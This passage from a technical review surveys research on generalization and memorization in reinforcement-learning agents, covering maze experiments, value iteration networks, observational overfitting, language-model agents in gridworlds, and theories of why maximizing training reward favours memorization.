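| 1,000 | 2.1 / 2.1 / 2.1 | 1.6 / 2.0 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 / 2.0 | −0.2 / −0.1 / 0.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 / 2.1 / 2.1 | 1.9 / 2.1 / 2.1 | 1.3 / 1.2 / 1.6 | −0.1 / −0.1 / 0.1 |

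On ordinary mazes, ConvNets clearly did better than MLPs on new levels when trained on at least 100 levels. With 1,000 training levels, the MLPs scored 1.6 and both groups of ConvNets scored 2.0. The ConvNets also did better with 100 and 10,000 levels, and at all three training set sizes when the flip probability p was 0.2. With ten levels, no type of network learned to play new mazes, and the ranking varied with the flip probability.

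One result fits the hypothesis poorly. At p = 0.4, objects still keep their usual sign 60% of the time, so a ConvNet could still exploit a weak pattern. Yet after training on 10,000 such levels, the MLPs earned 0.8 on the unchanged test levels, while the standard ConvNets earned 0.5 and the larger ones 0.6. This may be chance, but the hypothesis does not explain why MLPs would score higher.

### Do MLPs memorize better?

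Zhang and colleagues also conclude that MLPs fit the training levels better than standard ConvNets, but the evidence for this is much weaker. With 10,000 levels, the MLPs scored 0.1 higher at each of the three flip probabilities above zero, but the figures are rounded to one decimal place and have no error bars. With 100 levels at p = 0.5, the ConvNets scored 0.1 higher. Averaging only the best runs is also riskier here than in ordinary mazes, because a reward of 1.2 is far below the maximum, so lucky runs can score well above the rest.

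Judging by the published layer sizes, the MLPs had between about 360,000 and 2.7 million weights, while the largest standard ConvNet had just under 100,000. If the MLPs did memorize slightly more, their size could be the reason. The larger ConvNets, with up to about 7.7 million weights, earned 1.6 on the 10,000 random-reward levels, more than the MLPs.

Size does not explain everything either. At the storage rate that Song and Ye measured in Transformers, even the smallest MLP could hold about 280,000 bits, seven times what the signs of 10,000 levels require. The MLPs still earned only 1.3, probably because they had too little training on each level rather than too few weights.

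The larger ConvNets memorized random rewards best, yet when trained on 100 or more ordinary levels, they did at least as well on new mazes as the standard ConvNets. A network's capacity to memorize therefore does not by itself predict that it will fail on new levels.

This argument has a gap, because the list of larger ConvNets still included the two smallest designs from the standard list. At p = 0 the best three runs all reached the maximum in training, and the paper does not report which designs they used. Some of the agents that generalized well may therefore have had small networks, while the best memorizers at p = 0.5 probably had large ones.

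### Building planning into the network

Two years earlier, Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, had given a network a much stronger bias towards navigation. They built in a planning method called value iteration, which repeatedly updates the value of every cell on a map:

new value of a cell = highest, over all moves, of [reward + γ × old value of the cell the move leads to]

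Suppose the goal is worth 1 and γ is 0.9. The first update gives the neighbouring cells a value of 0.9, and the second gives the cells beyond them 0.81. Once the values have spread across the map, an agent can reach the goal from anywhere by always stepping to the neighbour with the highest value.

Each value iteration update performs the same local calculation in every cell, so a convolutional layer can compute it. The layer has one channel per action, and a second step keeps the highest value across channels in each cell. A value iteration network repeats these two steps 10 times for an 8 × 8 grid and 36 times for a 28 × 28 grid, using the same weights each time. The programmer supplies this structure, but the network learns the rewards and the effects of moves from data. In the gridworld experiments, it learned to assign a high reward to the goal and strongly negative rewards to obstacles.

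Tamar and colleagues compared these networks with ordinary ConvNets on maps that neither had seen. The networks learned by imitating shortest paths on 5,000 random maps in one set of experiments and by reinforcement learning in another. The table shows how often they reached the goal.

| Map size and training | Value iteration network | ConvNet |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8, imitation | 99.6% | 97.9% |
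| 16 × 16, imitation | 99.3% | 87.6% |
| 28 × 28, imitation | 97.0% | 74.2% |
| 8 × 8, reinforcement | 90.9% | 86.9% |
| 16 × 16, reinforcement | 82.5% | 33.1% |

The ConvNet in the last row was trained for twice as many iterations. The paper gives no success rates on the training maps for these runs, so the 33.1% may partly reflect slow learning as well as overfitting. Results from another task, with errors for both training and test layouts, help separate slow learning from overfitting. The agent had to steer a particle around obstacles, with 200 layouts for training and 40 for testing. The value iteration network's average final distance from the goal was 0.30 on the training layouts and 0.35 on the test layouts, compared with 0.39 and 0.59 for the ConvNet. The ConvNet therefore learned the training layouts less well and also had a larger drop in performance on new ones.

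Reusing weights in every repetition accounts for part of the benefit. When Tamar and colleagues gave each repetition its own weights, success on 16 × 16 maps fell from 99.3% to 95.6%. The drop was larger with a fifth of the training data, from 98.2% to 91.9%. Both versions could represent the same plan, but the one with separate weights had to learn each step independently, much as an MLP has to learn about each cell separately.

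### When the built-in structure fits badly

A strong architectural bias helps most when data are scarce and the bias suits the task. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) compared value iteration networks with an ordinary ConvNet and a general recurrent ConvNet, which has a memory but no built-in planning method. On 32 × 32 gridworlds, the value iteration network solved 80% of mazes after a million training steps, the recurrent network 30% and the ordinary ConvNet 3%. After ten million steps, the figures were 97%, 99% and 90%.

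They also tested the networks on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. After a billion steps, the recurrent network solved 99% of the test levels, the ordinary ConvNet 92% and the value iteration network 56%. The value iteration network plans cell by cell, which suits an agent moving through a fixed map, but in Sokoban the player's moves change the map.

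Even in mazes, the original design shares too much across cells. It uses the same weights for the effects of a move in every cell, although stepping towards a wall and stepping into an open corridor have different results. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning*, found that the original design's success rate fell well below 40% in 100 × 100 mazes, and to zero in 35 × 35 mazes when the route took more than 60 steps. Their version computes the effects of moves from the walls around each cell, using the same rule throughout the maze, and repeats the planning step up to 5,000 times. It solved nearly all of the 100 × 100 mazes.

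### Clues that work only in training

A network can also overfit to parts of its input that have nothing to do with how the game works. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) call this observational overfitting in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*. They found that agents in the *Sonic* benchmark relied heavily on the on-screen timer, which rises as the character advances through a level. An agent that saw only the scoreboard could reach the target reward in training. When the researchers covered the scoreboard during training, average test reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another.

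To isolate this effect, Song and colleagues gave agents two encodings of the same state in standard control tasks. One encoding was the same in every level, and the other was scrambled by a rule that changed with the level's seed. An agent could use either encoding in a single level, but only the first was useful in new levels. Wider or deeper networks often generalized better in these tasks, although the benefit depended on the task and the type of unit. Song and colleagues note that the maze study found no such pattern, and suggest that extra size may help mainly against this kind of overfitting. In a maze, the layout that identifies the level also determines the right route, so it cannot be hidden from the agent the way a scoreboard can.

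Song and colleagues then showed the agent only the scrambled encoding, so that it could succeed only by memorizing. In one control problem, a small ConvNet with 600,000 weights could memorize 30 levels but not 50. A deeper network with 622,000 weights could memorize two but not five, and a still deeper one with 823,000 could not memorize two. In CoinRun, the ranking was reversed, and the deepest of the three generalized best. Song and colleagues attribute this to implicit regularization, a tendency of training to settle on simpler solutions in some networks even without a penalty for complexity. The test cannot show whether the deeper networks were unable to store the levels or training failed to make them do so.

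In the mazes, by contrast, the larger ConvNets memorized more. The two results are compatible if design matters as much as the number of weights. Song and colleagues also trained a range of image-classification networks on 100 CoinRun levels. Most of them reached the maximum training score of 10, but their scores on new levels ranged from 3 to 6.5. Depth made almost no difference within one family, whose networks with 50, 101 and 152 layers scored 5.5, 5 and 5.5 on new levels.

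Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024) report in *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning* that observational overfitting can have two opposite causes. The layers that process the image may pass on too much, including details that make similar situations look unrelated, or too little, such as only a landmark that happened to mark the right turn in training. Hüyük and colleagues tell these causes apart by freezing the image layers and retraining the layers that choose the action. If the agent then does well, the image layers had kept the information it needed.

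The critic can also affect how much the network retains about individual levels, because the actor and critic often share most of their layers. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, gave the actor and critic separate networks in Procgen games. Compared with the shared network, the actor's network contained 20% less information about which training level the agent was on, and the critic's contained 35% more. Predicting the total reward apparently requires more level-specific detail than choosing the next move.

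### Averaging over position

Recent work on Procgen has returned to spatial invariance, which Zhang and colleagues credited for the ConvNets' success. An ordinary ConvNet is only partly spatially invariant, because its last convolutional layer usually feeds into a layer with separate weights for each position, as in an MLP. In Impala, a widely used network, that layer holds 84% of the weights.

In *Impoola*, Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) averaged each filter's output over the whole image before passing it to the next layer. The largest network of this kind scored 17% higher on unseen levels than the largest Impala network and had 35% fewer weights. When they shifted the characters in images from the game Bigfish, the new network's choice of action also changed less than the Impala network's.

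Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) followed up in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* by training both designs on 200 levels of each of the 16 Procgen games, at several image resolutions. On a scale where a random player scores 0 and an optimal one scores 1, most versions of both designs reached about 0.9 on the training levels. On unseen levels, the best version with averaging scored 0.674 and the best Impala version scored 0.527. As in the ordinary mazes, this difference barely showed in the training scores.

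Spatial invariance may be only part of the reason. Shrinking Impala's position-specific layer also improved its results, so having fewer weights there may itself help. An object's position on the screen is also sometimes useful. In CoinRun and Ninja, it shows where the object is relative to the player, because the image is always centred on the player. Impala did better in those two games in the 2025 experiments, especially early in training, but lost this lead on the harder versions, which had 1,000 training levels.

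## Results in other mazes and with other agents

In the 2018 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, agents saw the whole grid, and the mazes were at most 13 cells wide. A robot or video game character usually sees only its surroundings and may have to search a large area for its goal. Experiments in other mazes help show how far the 2018 findings depend on that simple setting.

### A single training layout

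Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, trained agents in a lava world with only one level, the smallest possible training set. The lava world is part of a set of small grids for testing the safety of learning agents. The agent has to reach a goal without stepping into a lake of lava. Reaching the goal earns 50 points and each step subtracts one, so an agent that arrives in ten steps scores 40. An episode lasts at most 100 steps. In the test, the safe bridge across the lava is one cell higher or lower than in training.

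An agent could pass this test by looking for the lava and walking around it, or by following a route learned in training that stayed well away from the lava. Leike and colleagues trained agents with A2C, a version of A3C whose workers update the network together, and with Rainbow, an improved form of DQN. Both received the whole grid as a table of numbers and used a small MLP. After a million training steps, the A2C agents averaged −78.5 in the test and the Rainbow agents −72.5. The agents behaved erratically, for example running straight at the lava or pushing against the same wall for the entire episode.

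Seeing the full grid helped the agents little because they had never needed to. In a single layout, the numbers that represent the lava never change, so nothing in training indicates that the route should depend on them. The network can earn the full training reward by linking each position to a move. Leike and colleagues deliberately avoided training on many layouts because a shifted bridge would then have resembled the training examples. Their result therefore cannot show how many layouts would have been enough.

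The average score also doesn't distinguish stepping into lava from getting stuck, though the two failures matter differently in practice. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) counted them separately in 5 × 5 lava grids, treating a timeout as acceptable and lava as a catastrophe. It also introduced a harder version in which the agent starts with a view of 3 × 3 cells and uncovers the map as it moves.

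### Mazes seen from the inside

Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues tested agents in three-dimensional mazes in *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation* (February 2018), which appeared two months before the maze study. The agent has a first-person view of the corridors. Each time it reaches the goal, it earns 10 points and returns to a starting position, while the goal stays in place. It has 1,200 steps to reach the goal as often as it can. The agent learns with A3C and uses a recurrent network as its memory.

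An agent that learns its way around should need less time once it has found the goal. Dhiman and colleagues measured this with a ratio:

latency ratio = time needed to reach the goal first ÷ average time needed to reach it again

If the agent first reaches the goal at step 300, then again at steps 450, 600 and 750, its later searches take 150 steps each, so the ratio of first to later search time is 2. An agent that searches from scratch every time has a ratio of about 1. The researchers also compared the distance the agent walked on its later searches with the shortest route.

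When agents were trained and tested on a single maze with a fixed goal, they took almost the shortest route. Their latency ratio was about 1 only because they had learned the goal's location in training. When the goal moved between episodes, the ratio was generally above 1, so the agents used what they knew about the maze, but their routes were longer than necessary.

Agents trained on 1,000 mazes did much worse. Even on ten of their own training mazes, their latency ratio was close to 1 and they took long detours. On 100 unseen mazes, the average reward rose when the number of training mazes increased from 10 to 100, then stayed flat at 500 and 1,000. The latency ratio on the unseen mazes also provided no evidence that the agents were using the layout.

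Dhiman and colleagues suggest that these agents had learned a general way of exploring, and that 100 mazes offered enough variety to learn it. To look more closely, they built two simple maps, each with only two routes to the goal. On a square loop, the agents took the shorter route 50.4% of the time, no better than chance, because they set off in whichever direction they were facing. On the other map, they took the shorter route 42.6% of the time, but the spread was so large that this is also consistent with chance.

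The agents trained on 1,000 mazes had therefore neither memorized the mazes nor learned to map them. Either ability would have let them return to the goal quickly in their training mazes, and mapping would have let them do so in new mazes too. Unlike the overfitted agents in the BASIC mazes, they could have a small generalization gap simply because they searched as inefficiently in their training mazes as in new ones.

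These agents did not memorize their mazes, perhaps because doing so was harder than memorizing levels in the random-reward test. An agent in that test recognizes each level at once and has very little to store about it, whereas an agent in a first-person maze has to recognize the level from views of corridors and store how they connect. Dhiman and colleagues also randomized the wall textures so that agents would not rely on them. But they tested only one network design, and a larger network or longer training might have led to more memorization.

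Brunner, Richter and colleagues (2017), in *Teaching a Machine to Read Maps with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, got far better results in the same simulator with only 100 training mazes. They also used A3C, but their agent received a rough compass and a map with the target marked on it. The agent worked out its position by comparing the map with what it saw. A hand-written algorithm then calculated the shortest route, and a small network learned to follow it. During training, the agent also received its true position.

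Brunner and colleagues tested this agent on 900 unseen mazes, allowing up to 4,500 steps in each. It found the target in at least 99% of mazes up to the largest training size, 13 × 13 cells. It succeeded in 91% of mazes of 21 × 21 cells, which have about three times as much walkable space. A hundred training mazes were evidently enough for the agent to learn to read a map and follow directions when it did not also have to learn mapping and planning from rewards.

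### A small window onto a large maze

Cobbe and colleagues studied a case between the fully visible grid and the first-person maze. In RandomMazes, which they tested alongside CoinRun, the agent looks down on a square maze but sees only the 9 × 9 cells around it. The mazes range from 3 to 25 cells in width. The agent solves a level by reaching the goal within 500 steps. The average score measures the share of levels solved, as in CoinRun. The agents had a recurrent network and trained for 256 million steps.

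| Training levels | Training mazes solved | New mazes solved | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92.1% | 68.1% | 24.0 |
| 4,000 | 92.9% | 77.8% | 15.1 |
| 16,000 | 99.2% | 87.5% | 11.7 |
| 32,000 | 98.6% | 93.1% | 5.5 |
| 64,000 | 98.6% | 97.7% | 0.9 |
| 128,000 | 99.1% | 99.1% | 0.0 |

Cobbe and colleagues describe the gap as sizeable even at 20,000 levels, which fits the figures for 16,000 and 32,000. In the BASIC mazes, by comparison, 1,000 levels were enough to bring the test reward to 2.0 out of 2.1.

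Several things make RandomMazes harder than BASIC. In a 25 × 25 maze, the agent's window covers 81 of 625 cells, or 13%, so the agent usually has to search for the goal and remember which corridors it has tried. The mazes also vary in size and wall arrangement, whereas BASIC rooms are empty. Memory may also give the agent new ways to overfit, since a recurrent network could learn to recognize a training maze from the first few steps and then follow a stored route. Cobbe and colleagues did not test this, but they question how well their type of recurrent network suits the task.

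The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the limited view, because the learning algorithm and the network also differed from those in the maze study. The agents received images of 64 × 64 pixels, far more than such a simple maze requires, but image size is unlikely to have caused the overfitting, because smaller images led to similar overfitting.

The agents trained on 1,000 levels solved only 92% of their own training mazes, while those trained on 16,000 solved 99%, so the larger training set was apparently easier to master. Training performance also eventually improved with more levels in CoinRun-Platforms, a larger version of CoinRun in which the agent has to explore and retrace its steps to collect coins. The average training score fell from 14.0 to 10.4 as the number of training levels rose from 100 to 1,600, but it reached 16.0 with unlimited levels. The test score rose throughout,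 from 2.2 to 15.9.

Cobbe and colleagues attribute the later rise to the mixture of easy and hard levels, which lets agents use skills learned on some levels to do better on others. The earlier fall probably happens because memorizing levels gets harder as their number grows. There is no such recovery with random rewards because knowing the reward signs in one maze doesn't help in another.

In RandomMazes, the test score was still improving well beyond 10,000 mazes, so the flat curve in the first-person mazes may not mean that 100 mazes contain all the variety an agent needs. The agents of Dhiman and colleagues may have needed many more mazes, or a network better at learning from them. However, a RandomMazes episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, so even a score of 99% doesn't show that the agent could find its way back.

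### New goals in familiar mazes

An agent can remember a maze without being able to use that memory for a new purpose. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) based their test of this on classic experiments with rats. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water they passed in a maze, but went straight there when they later became hungry or thirsty.

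For the artificial version, Lampinen and colleagues generated 3,072 gridworld mazes, each with 49 small rooms and 20 objects. The agent could see 5 × 5 cells. In each maze, 15 objects served as goals during training, and the agent often passed the other five but never had to go to them until the test. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they tested the agent in familiar mazes and changed only the goals.

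Agents did much worse with the new goals than with the old ones, even though their training had included reconstructing everything they saw. They did better when the experimenters gave them stored memories of earlier episodes, including at least one memory that contained useful information. But with only 100 training mazes, even these agents did poorly on the new goals.

The uneven distribution of mazes may help to explain this. The nth most common maze appeared with a frequency proportional to 1/n, so the 100 most common mazes made up about 60% of the episodes, and nearly 3,000 rarer ones made up the rest. Each episode set five goals in the same maze. In a rare maze, an agent gains more from what it has just seen than from what it learned long ago, which encourages it to learn how to use memories. With 100 mazes, it can get further by storing routes in its weights.

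Lampinen and colleagues do not determine the cause. They also trained agents to imitate the best routes, and these agents benefited from stored memories after training on only 100 mazes, although these mazes were smaller. The number of mazes an agent needs therefore seems to depend on both its training method and its task.

### New kinds of map

An agent can also specialize in a type of maze without memorizing any particular one. In *Beyond Specialization*, Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots that detect obstacles with a laser scanner. Their four map generators produced scattered obstacles, mazes, irregular networks of passages, and layouts assembled from tiles. They replaced the maps every million steps during a 100-million-step training run, which left little opportunity to memorize individual maps.

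The table gives the percentage of successful runs on 1,000 test maps of each type, averaged over three training runs.

| Training maps | Scattered obstacles | Mazes | Passages | Tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered obstacles | 99.5 | 3.3 | 49.6 | 50.5 |
| Mazes | 84.6 | 75.1 | 65.5 | 41.9 |
| Passages | 93.6 | 50.9 | 96.9 | 80.4 |
| Tiles | 98.7 | 58.9 | 93.5 | 93.4 |
| All four types | 99.1 | 76.7 | 97.0 | 93.2 |

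Robots trained among scattered obstacles had learned to drive straight at the goal, so in mazes they hit a wall 97% of the time. Robots trained in mazes had learned to move fast along corridors, and in open spaces they overshot the goal and circled it until time ran out. Robots trained on all four types of map did about as well on each type as robots trained only on that type. Jestel and colleagues conclude that the variety of map generators matters most for generalization.

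Even robots trained on all four types ran out of time in 19% of the mazes, mostly because they could not keep to a long detour. In a second experiment, Jestel and colleagues added directions from a path planner that knew the map. The directions pointed to five waypoints, half a metre apart, along the shortest route. They raised the success rate in mazes from 70.3% to 98.8%, while a recurrent memory without the planner raised it to 81.0%.

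The robots relied mainly on the planner to find their way. A simple controller that followed the same planned route with no learning solved 96.8% of the mazes at one metre per second. At two metres per second it solved fewer than 1%, because it could not slow down for tight turns. The trained robots slowed down where necessary and could reach three metres per second elsewhere. As in the map-reading experiment of Brunner and colleagues, the network was given the plan and only had to learn a local skill, which carried over easily to new mazes.

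### Language models in gridworlds

Most of the agents described so far began with random weights, whereas a language model has already learned from a vast amount of text, which probably includes descriptions of mazes, keys and lava. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the grids of Leike and colleagues into rows of characters, which the model reads before replying with a move. Their instructions left out the aim of the game, partly because the models might have read about these grids before. The models still recognized that L stood for lava, which the networks of 2017 could have learned only from experience.

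Recognizing lava as a hazard was not enough for GPT-5-mini to cross the lava world reliably. With no training on the task, it averaged −34, where about 40 is possible. In one episode it misjudged its column. It reasoned that it was below the gap beside the lava when it was still below the lava itself, so it moved up and scored −55.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained four smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, using GRPO. Before training, the models' average scores were between −52 and −60. An agent that walks into the lava on its second step scores −52. Training succeeded for all four, and the reward in validation episodes rose closely in step with the training reward. It is uncertain whether the validation episodes used the shifted bridge, so this may not be the clear improvement on the 2017 agents that it appears to be. Without the shift, the result shows that the models learned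 the task but not whether they could cope with the change.

Earlier knowledge can also misdirect training. In another grid, the agent has to reach a goal on an island without entering the water. The smaller models treated water as the goal, probably because entering either one ends the episode. Ending the episode early also loses fewer points than wandering, so training reinforced the mistake. One run with the largest model avoided this mistake and reached nearly the maximum score, but the others did not do so reliably.

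Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, measured transfer more directly. They trained two Qwen models with GRPO in BabyAI, the gridworld with written instructions, and divided its tasks into easy and hard by how well the larger model did before training. Training on easy tasks alone raised the smaller model's score on hard test tasks from 48.0 to 79.0 out of 100, slightly more than training on hard tasks did. The larger model improved from 47.9 to 76.1. Both models did best after training on easy tasks and then hard ones.

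Much less carried over to other environments. Xi and colleagues tested the models trained in BabyAI on online shopping (WebShop), answering questions with a search engine (SearchQA), crafting items in a Minecraft-like game (TextCraft) and household tasks (ALFWorld):

| Test environment | 3 billion weights, before | 3 billion, after BabyAI | 7 billion weights, before | 7 billion, after BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
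| BabyAI | 61.8 | 86.6 | 67.0 | 88.8 |
| WebShop | 15.3 | 28.4 | 28.6 | 10.3 |
| SearchQA | 23.7 | 22.6 | 31.2 | 29.4 |
| TextCraft | 14.5 | 16.8 | 33.6 | 39.3 |
| ALFWorld | 13.2 | 4.5 | 26.6 | 28.1 |

Training in BabyAI nearly doubled the smaller model's score in WebShop but cut the larger model's by almost two thirds. Across the four other environments, the smaller model gained 1.4 points on average and the larger one lost 3.2. Training in any of the other environments, by contrast, improved both models' scores in BabyAI by 2 to 13 points.

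Xi and colleagues link such differences to the background knowledge each environment requires and the form of its observations and actions. BabyAI provides a list of valid actions at every step and requires little world knowledge. A model trained there may get better at choosing from a list without learning to write a useful search query, whereas a model trained in another environment can still use the list when one is provided.

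These scores measure transfer but not memorization. Xi and colleagues compare test results before and after training but don't report the reward on the training tasks, so the generalization gap can't be calculated. A language model's earlier training may also have included similar tasks, which makes it harder to be sure that a test level is new. When a network starts from random weights, the experimenter knows every maze it has been trained on.

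## Why maximizing training reward can favour memorization

Nearly all the agents described so far learned by trying to maximize reward on their training levels. Since 2018, several groups have argued that this goal can itself lead agents to memorize. Their accounts start from a common mathematical description of levels.

### Levels as contexts

The standard model of a reinforcement learning task is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, and rules that determine the reward and the probability of each possible next state from the current state and action alone. A contextual Markov decision process adds a context, which the environment draws at random at the start of each episode and keeps until the episode ends. In the mazes, the context is the level.

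If J(π, c) is the average reward that policy π earns in context c, the training objective and the real goal are different averages:

training objective = average of J(π, c) over the training levels

real goal = average of J(π, c) over all levels the generator can produce

Researchers differ on whether the agent can see the context. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) treats it as a visible part of the state, while *DRED* (Garcin, Doran and colleagues, 2024) treats it as hidden. The context is visible in the ordinary BASIC mazes, since the map shows everything that affects the reward. In the random-reward test, the agent sees the layout but not the signs of the rewards, so part of the context is hidden.

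### When memory earns more than skill

*Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertran et al., 2020) proves that, on the training levels, the best policy that identifies which level it is in gets at least as much reward as the best policy that relies only on general rules. The level-identifying policy can get far more if the seed also fixes events that would otherwise be random.

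A slot-machine problem shows how maximizing training reward can favour memorization. Suppose one of ten machines pays out half the time and the others pay out 40% of the time. The best general policy always plays that one machine and wins half its plays. But a fixed seed determines in advance which machines will pay at each step. The chance that no machine pays at a given step is 0.5 × 0.6⁹, or about 0.5%, so an agent that has memorized a winning machine for every step wins about 99.5% of the time. With a new seed, the same sequence wins only about 41% of the time.

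Bertran and colleagues found a milder version of this in CoinRun, where reaching the coin earns 10 points. An agent trained on 500 levels averaged 9.74 on those levels and 7.47 on new ones. An agent trained on unlimited levels averaged 9.14 on the same 500 levels and 9.05 on new ones. The second agent therefore did better on new levels but worse on the 500 levels. It also tended to take longer to reach the coin on those 500, though the difference varied widely between levels. An agent that knows a level can take a running jump without checking for a hazard at the landing point.

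Memorization has no advantage in an ordinary BASIC maze, because the agent sees the whole maze and a general rule already earns the maximum reward of 2.1. The training objective therefore doesn't favour either solution, and which one the agent learns depends on the network and the learning algorithm. Memorization has an advantage when the agent cannot see something that affects its reward, such as the far side of a gap in CoinRun or the reward signs in the random-reward test.

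### The image-guessing game

Ghosh and colleagues argue that maximizing training reward can be the wrong strategy even when the agent sees everything. They demonstrate this with a game in which the agent sees a small picture of clothing and guesses which of ten labels it has. A correct guess earns 0 and ends the episode. After a wrong guess, the agent loses a point and guesses again for the same picture, up to 20 times.

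On a training picture, the best policy is to give the correct label every time. On a new picture, the agent may be wrong. Suppose that the training pictures justify 60% confidence that a new one shows a T-shirt, 30% that it shows a coat and 10% that it shows a shirt. The average rewards of different strategies would be:

| Strategy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Guess "T-shirt" every time | −8.0 |
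| Guess "T-shirt" once, then guess randomly among all ten labels | −3.5 |
| Choose randomly each time, with probabilities of 47%, 33% and 19% | −1.7 |
| Guess "T-shirt", then "coat", then "shirt" | −0.5 |

The first strategy loses 20 points whenever the picture does not show a T-shirt, which happens 40% of the time. The last strategy works by elimination, so it must remember its earlier guesses. Without memory, the best strategy is to choose each label with a probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being correct, which gives the percentages in the third row. If the game allowed only one guess, always choosing "T-shirt" would be best. Ordinary image classification allows only one guess, so the problem does not arise there.

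Ghosh and colleagues trained a DQN agent on 10,000 pictures. They filled its replay buffer with every combination of picture and label beforehand, so poor exploration could not explain a failure. They compared it with a version that guessed randomly after its first mistake and with a classifier that worked by elimination. All three did equally well on the training pictures, but the unmodified DQN agent did worst on new ones because it kept repeating its wrong guesses.

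### How a visible maze can be partly hidden

Ghosh and colleagues generalize this example by considering every environment consistent with the training levels. In the guessing game, each such environment is a way of labelling pictures that agrees with the training labels. The agent starts with prior beliefs about how likely each environment is and updates them on what it learns in training. A new level is then like an episode in an environment drawn at random according to the updated beliefs, where the agent does not know which environment it is in.

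They call this an epistemic POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process), where "epistemic" refers to the agent's limited knowledge. They prove that a policy's average reward in this imagined task equals its expected reward at test time if the prior beliefs are correct. The best policy usually needs memory, because what happens early in an episode can show which environment the agent is in. The best policy without memory may need to act randomly.

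*Why generalization in RL is difficult* (Ghosh, 2021), a shorter account of the same work, applies the idea to a maze that the agent sees from above. An agent that walks into a wall in a new maze could conclude that its plan was wrong and try something else. Standard training gives it no reason to learn this, because a well-trained agent doesn't make such mistakes in its training mazes.

The 2018 agents show some of this behaviour. Agent-1 walked into walls 134 times in one episode when it started from an unfamiliar corner. It sampled its actions, so it could have tried others, but it was evidently too confident in its wrong choices. Ghosh and colleagues prove that general methods of adding randomness, such as an entropy bonus, can fall far short of the best policy because the right amount of randomness depends on how uncertain the agent should be. An agent should explore more in an unfamiliar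 maze than in a familiar one.

A remedy called LEEP trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalizes each for departing from a combined policy. The combined policy keeps any action that at least one of the four is likely to take. With 200 training levels per game, LEEP did better than PPO on new levels in three of four Procgen games and equally well in the fourth.

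When PPO was trained on only 50 levels of the Procgen maze game, its test reward fell during training until it was below the untrained policy's. LEEP avoided this decline. Zhang and colleagues had earlier found that test reward fell during long training for a few agents with small training sets but stayed stable for many others.

An agent can use memory to learn from its mistakes, but it can also use it to recognize a training level, so adding memory is not enough to make an agent adapt. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023) found that recurrent memory lowered the test reward of ordinary reward-maximizing agents in the games Maze and Jumper after training on 200 levels. In Maze, the same kind of memory helped agents whose goal was to explore, regardless of the number of training levels.

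The epistemic account explains why overconfidence hurts an agent's performance in a new maze, but not why an agent trained on ten mazes fails to learn that diamonds are valuable everywhere. Whether it learns this depends on the prior beliefs, which the theory does not specify, and on how closely training a neural network resembles updating them.

### Measuring how much a network reveals about the level

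Another account concerns what the network represents internally. *How the Level Sampling Process Impacts Zero-Shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that sees only neighbouring cells and can find its goal by following a trail of coloured tiles. One training level also has a shortcut. If the agent recognizes that level from its first view, it can ignore the trail and take the shortcut, but it will then go wrong in any new level that looks the same at the start.

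One argument is that the critic encourages memorization. Two levels may look identical at first but lead to different total rewards, so the critic can predict both totals exactly only if the network can tell the levels apart. When the actor and critic share layers, the actor also receives the information that distinguishes the levels.

In their 2024 paper, Garcin and colleagues state a limit on the generalization gap:

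GenGap(π) ≤ √[ (2D² / |L|) × I(L; π) ]

The symbols mean:

- GenGap(π): the generalization gap of policy π
- D: a constant such that the expected return always lies between −D/2 and D/2
- L: the set of training levels, and |L| the number of levels in it
- I(L; π): the mutual information between the level and the policy, or how much the policy's action probabilities reveal about which training level the agent is in

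Mutual information is zero if the action probabilities reveal nothing about the level. If they identify the level exactly and all levels are equally common, the mutual information is ln |L|, which is about 5.3 for 200 levels.

The information in the action probabilities is hard to measure, so Garcin and colleagues measured it in the last layer that the actor and critic share. The policy is computed from this layer and cannot contain more information about the level than the layer does. They trained a linear classifier to identify the level from the layer's output, then tested it on fresh episodes:

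estimated information = ln |L| + average of ln(probability that the classifier gave to the correct level)

With 200 levels, the estimate is 0 if the classifier gives every level the same probability, and 5.3 if it is always certain and correct. The estimate tends to be too low because a better classifier might extract more information.

Across the 16 Procgen games and five ways of choosing training levels, the estimate had a correlation of 0.6 with the generalization gap. With ordinary random choice of levels, the classifier identified the correct one 49% of the time on average, compared with 0.5% for guessing. The results varied greatly between games:

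| Game | Level identified | Estimated information | Training reward | Test reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 92.0% | 4.81 | 12.6 | 9.3 |
| Maze | 65.5% | 4.27 | 9.3 | 5.3 |
| Bossfight | 60.2% | 4.19 | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| CoinRun | 22.3% | 2.29 | 9.5 | 8.7 |
| Leaper | 11.6% | 1.06 | 4.4 | 4.5 |

The amount of information a network holds about a level does not always predict how well the agent will do on new levels. Networks held about the same amount of information about the level in Maze and Bossfight, but agents lost 43% of their reward on new Maze levels and only 8% on new Bossfight levels. A network may represent a level in detail without the agent's success depending on that level. This is especially likely when the agent sees the full map, because the layout it needs to plan a route also identifies the maze.

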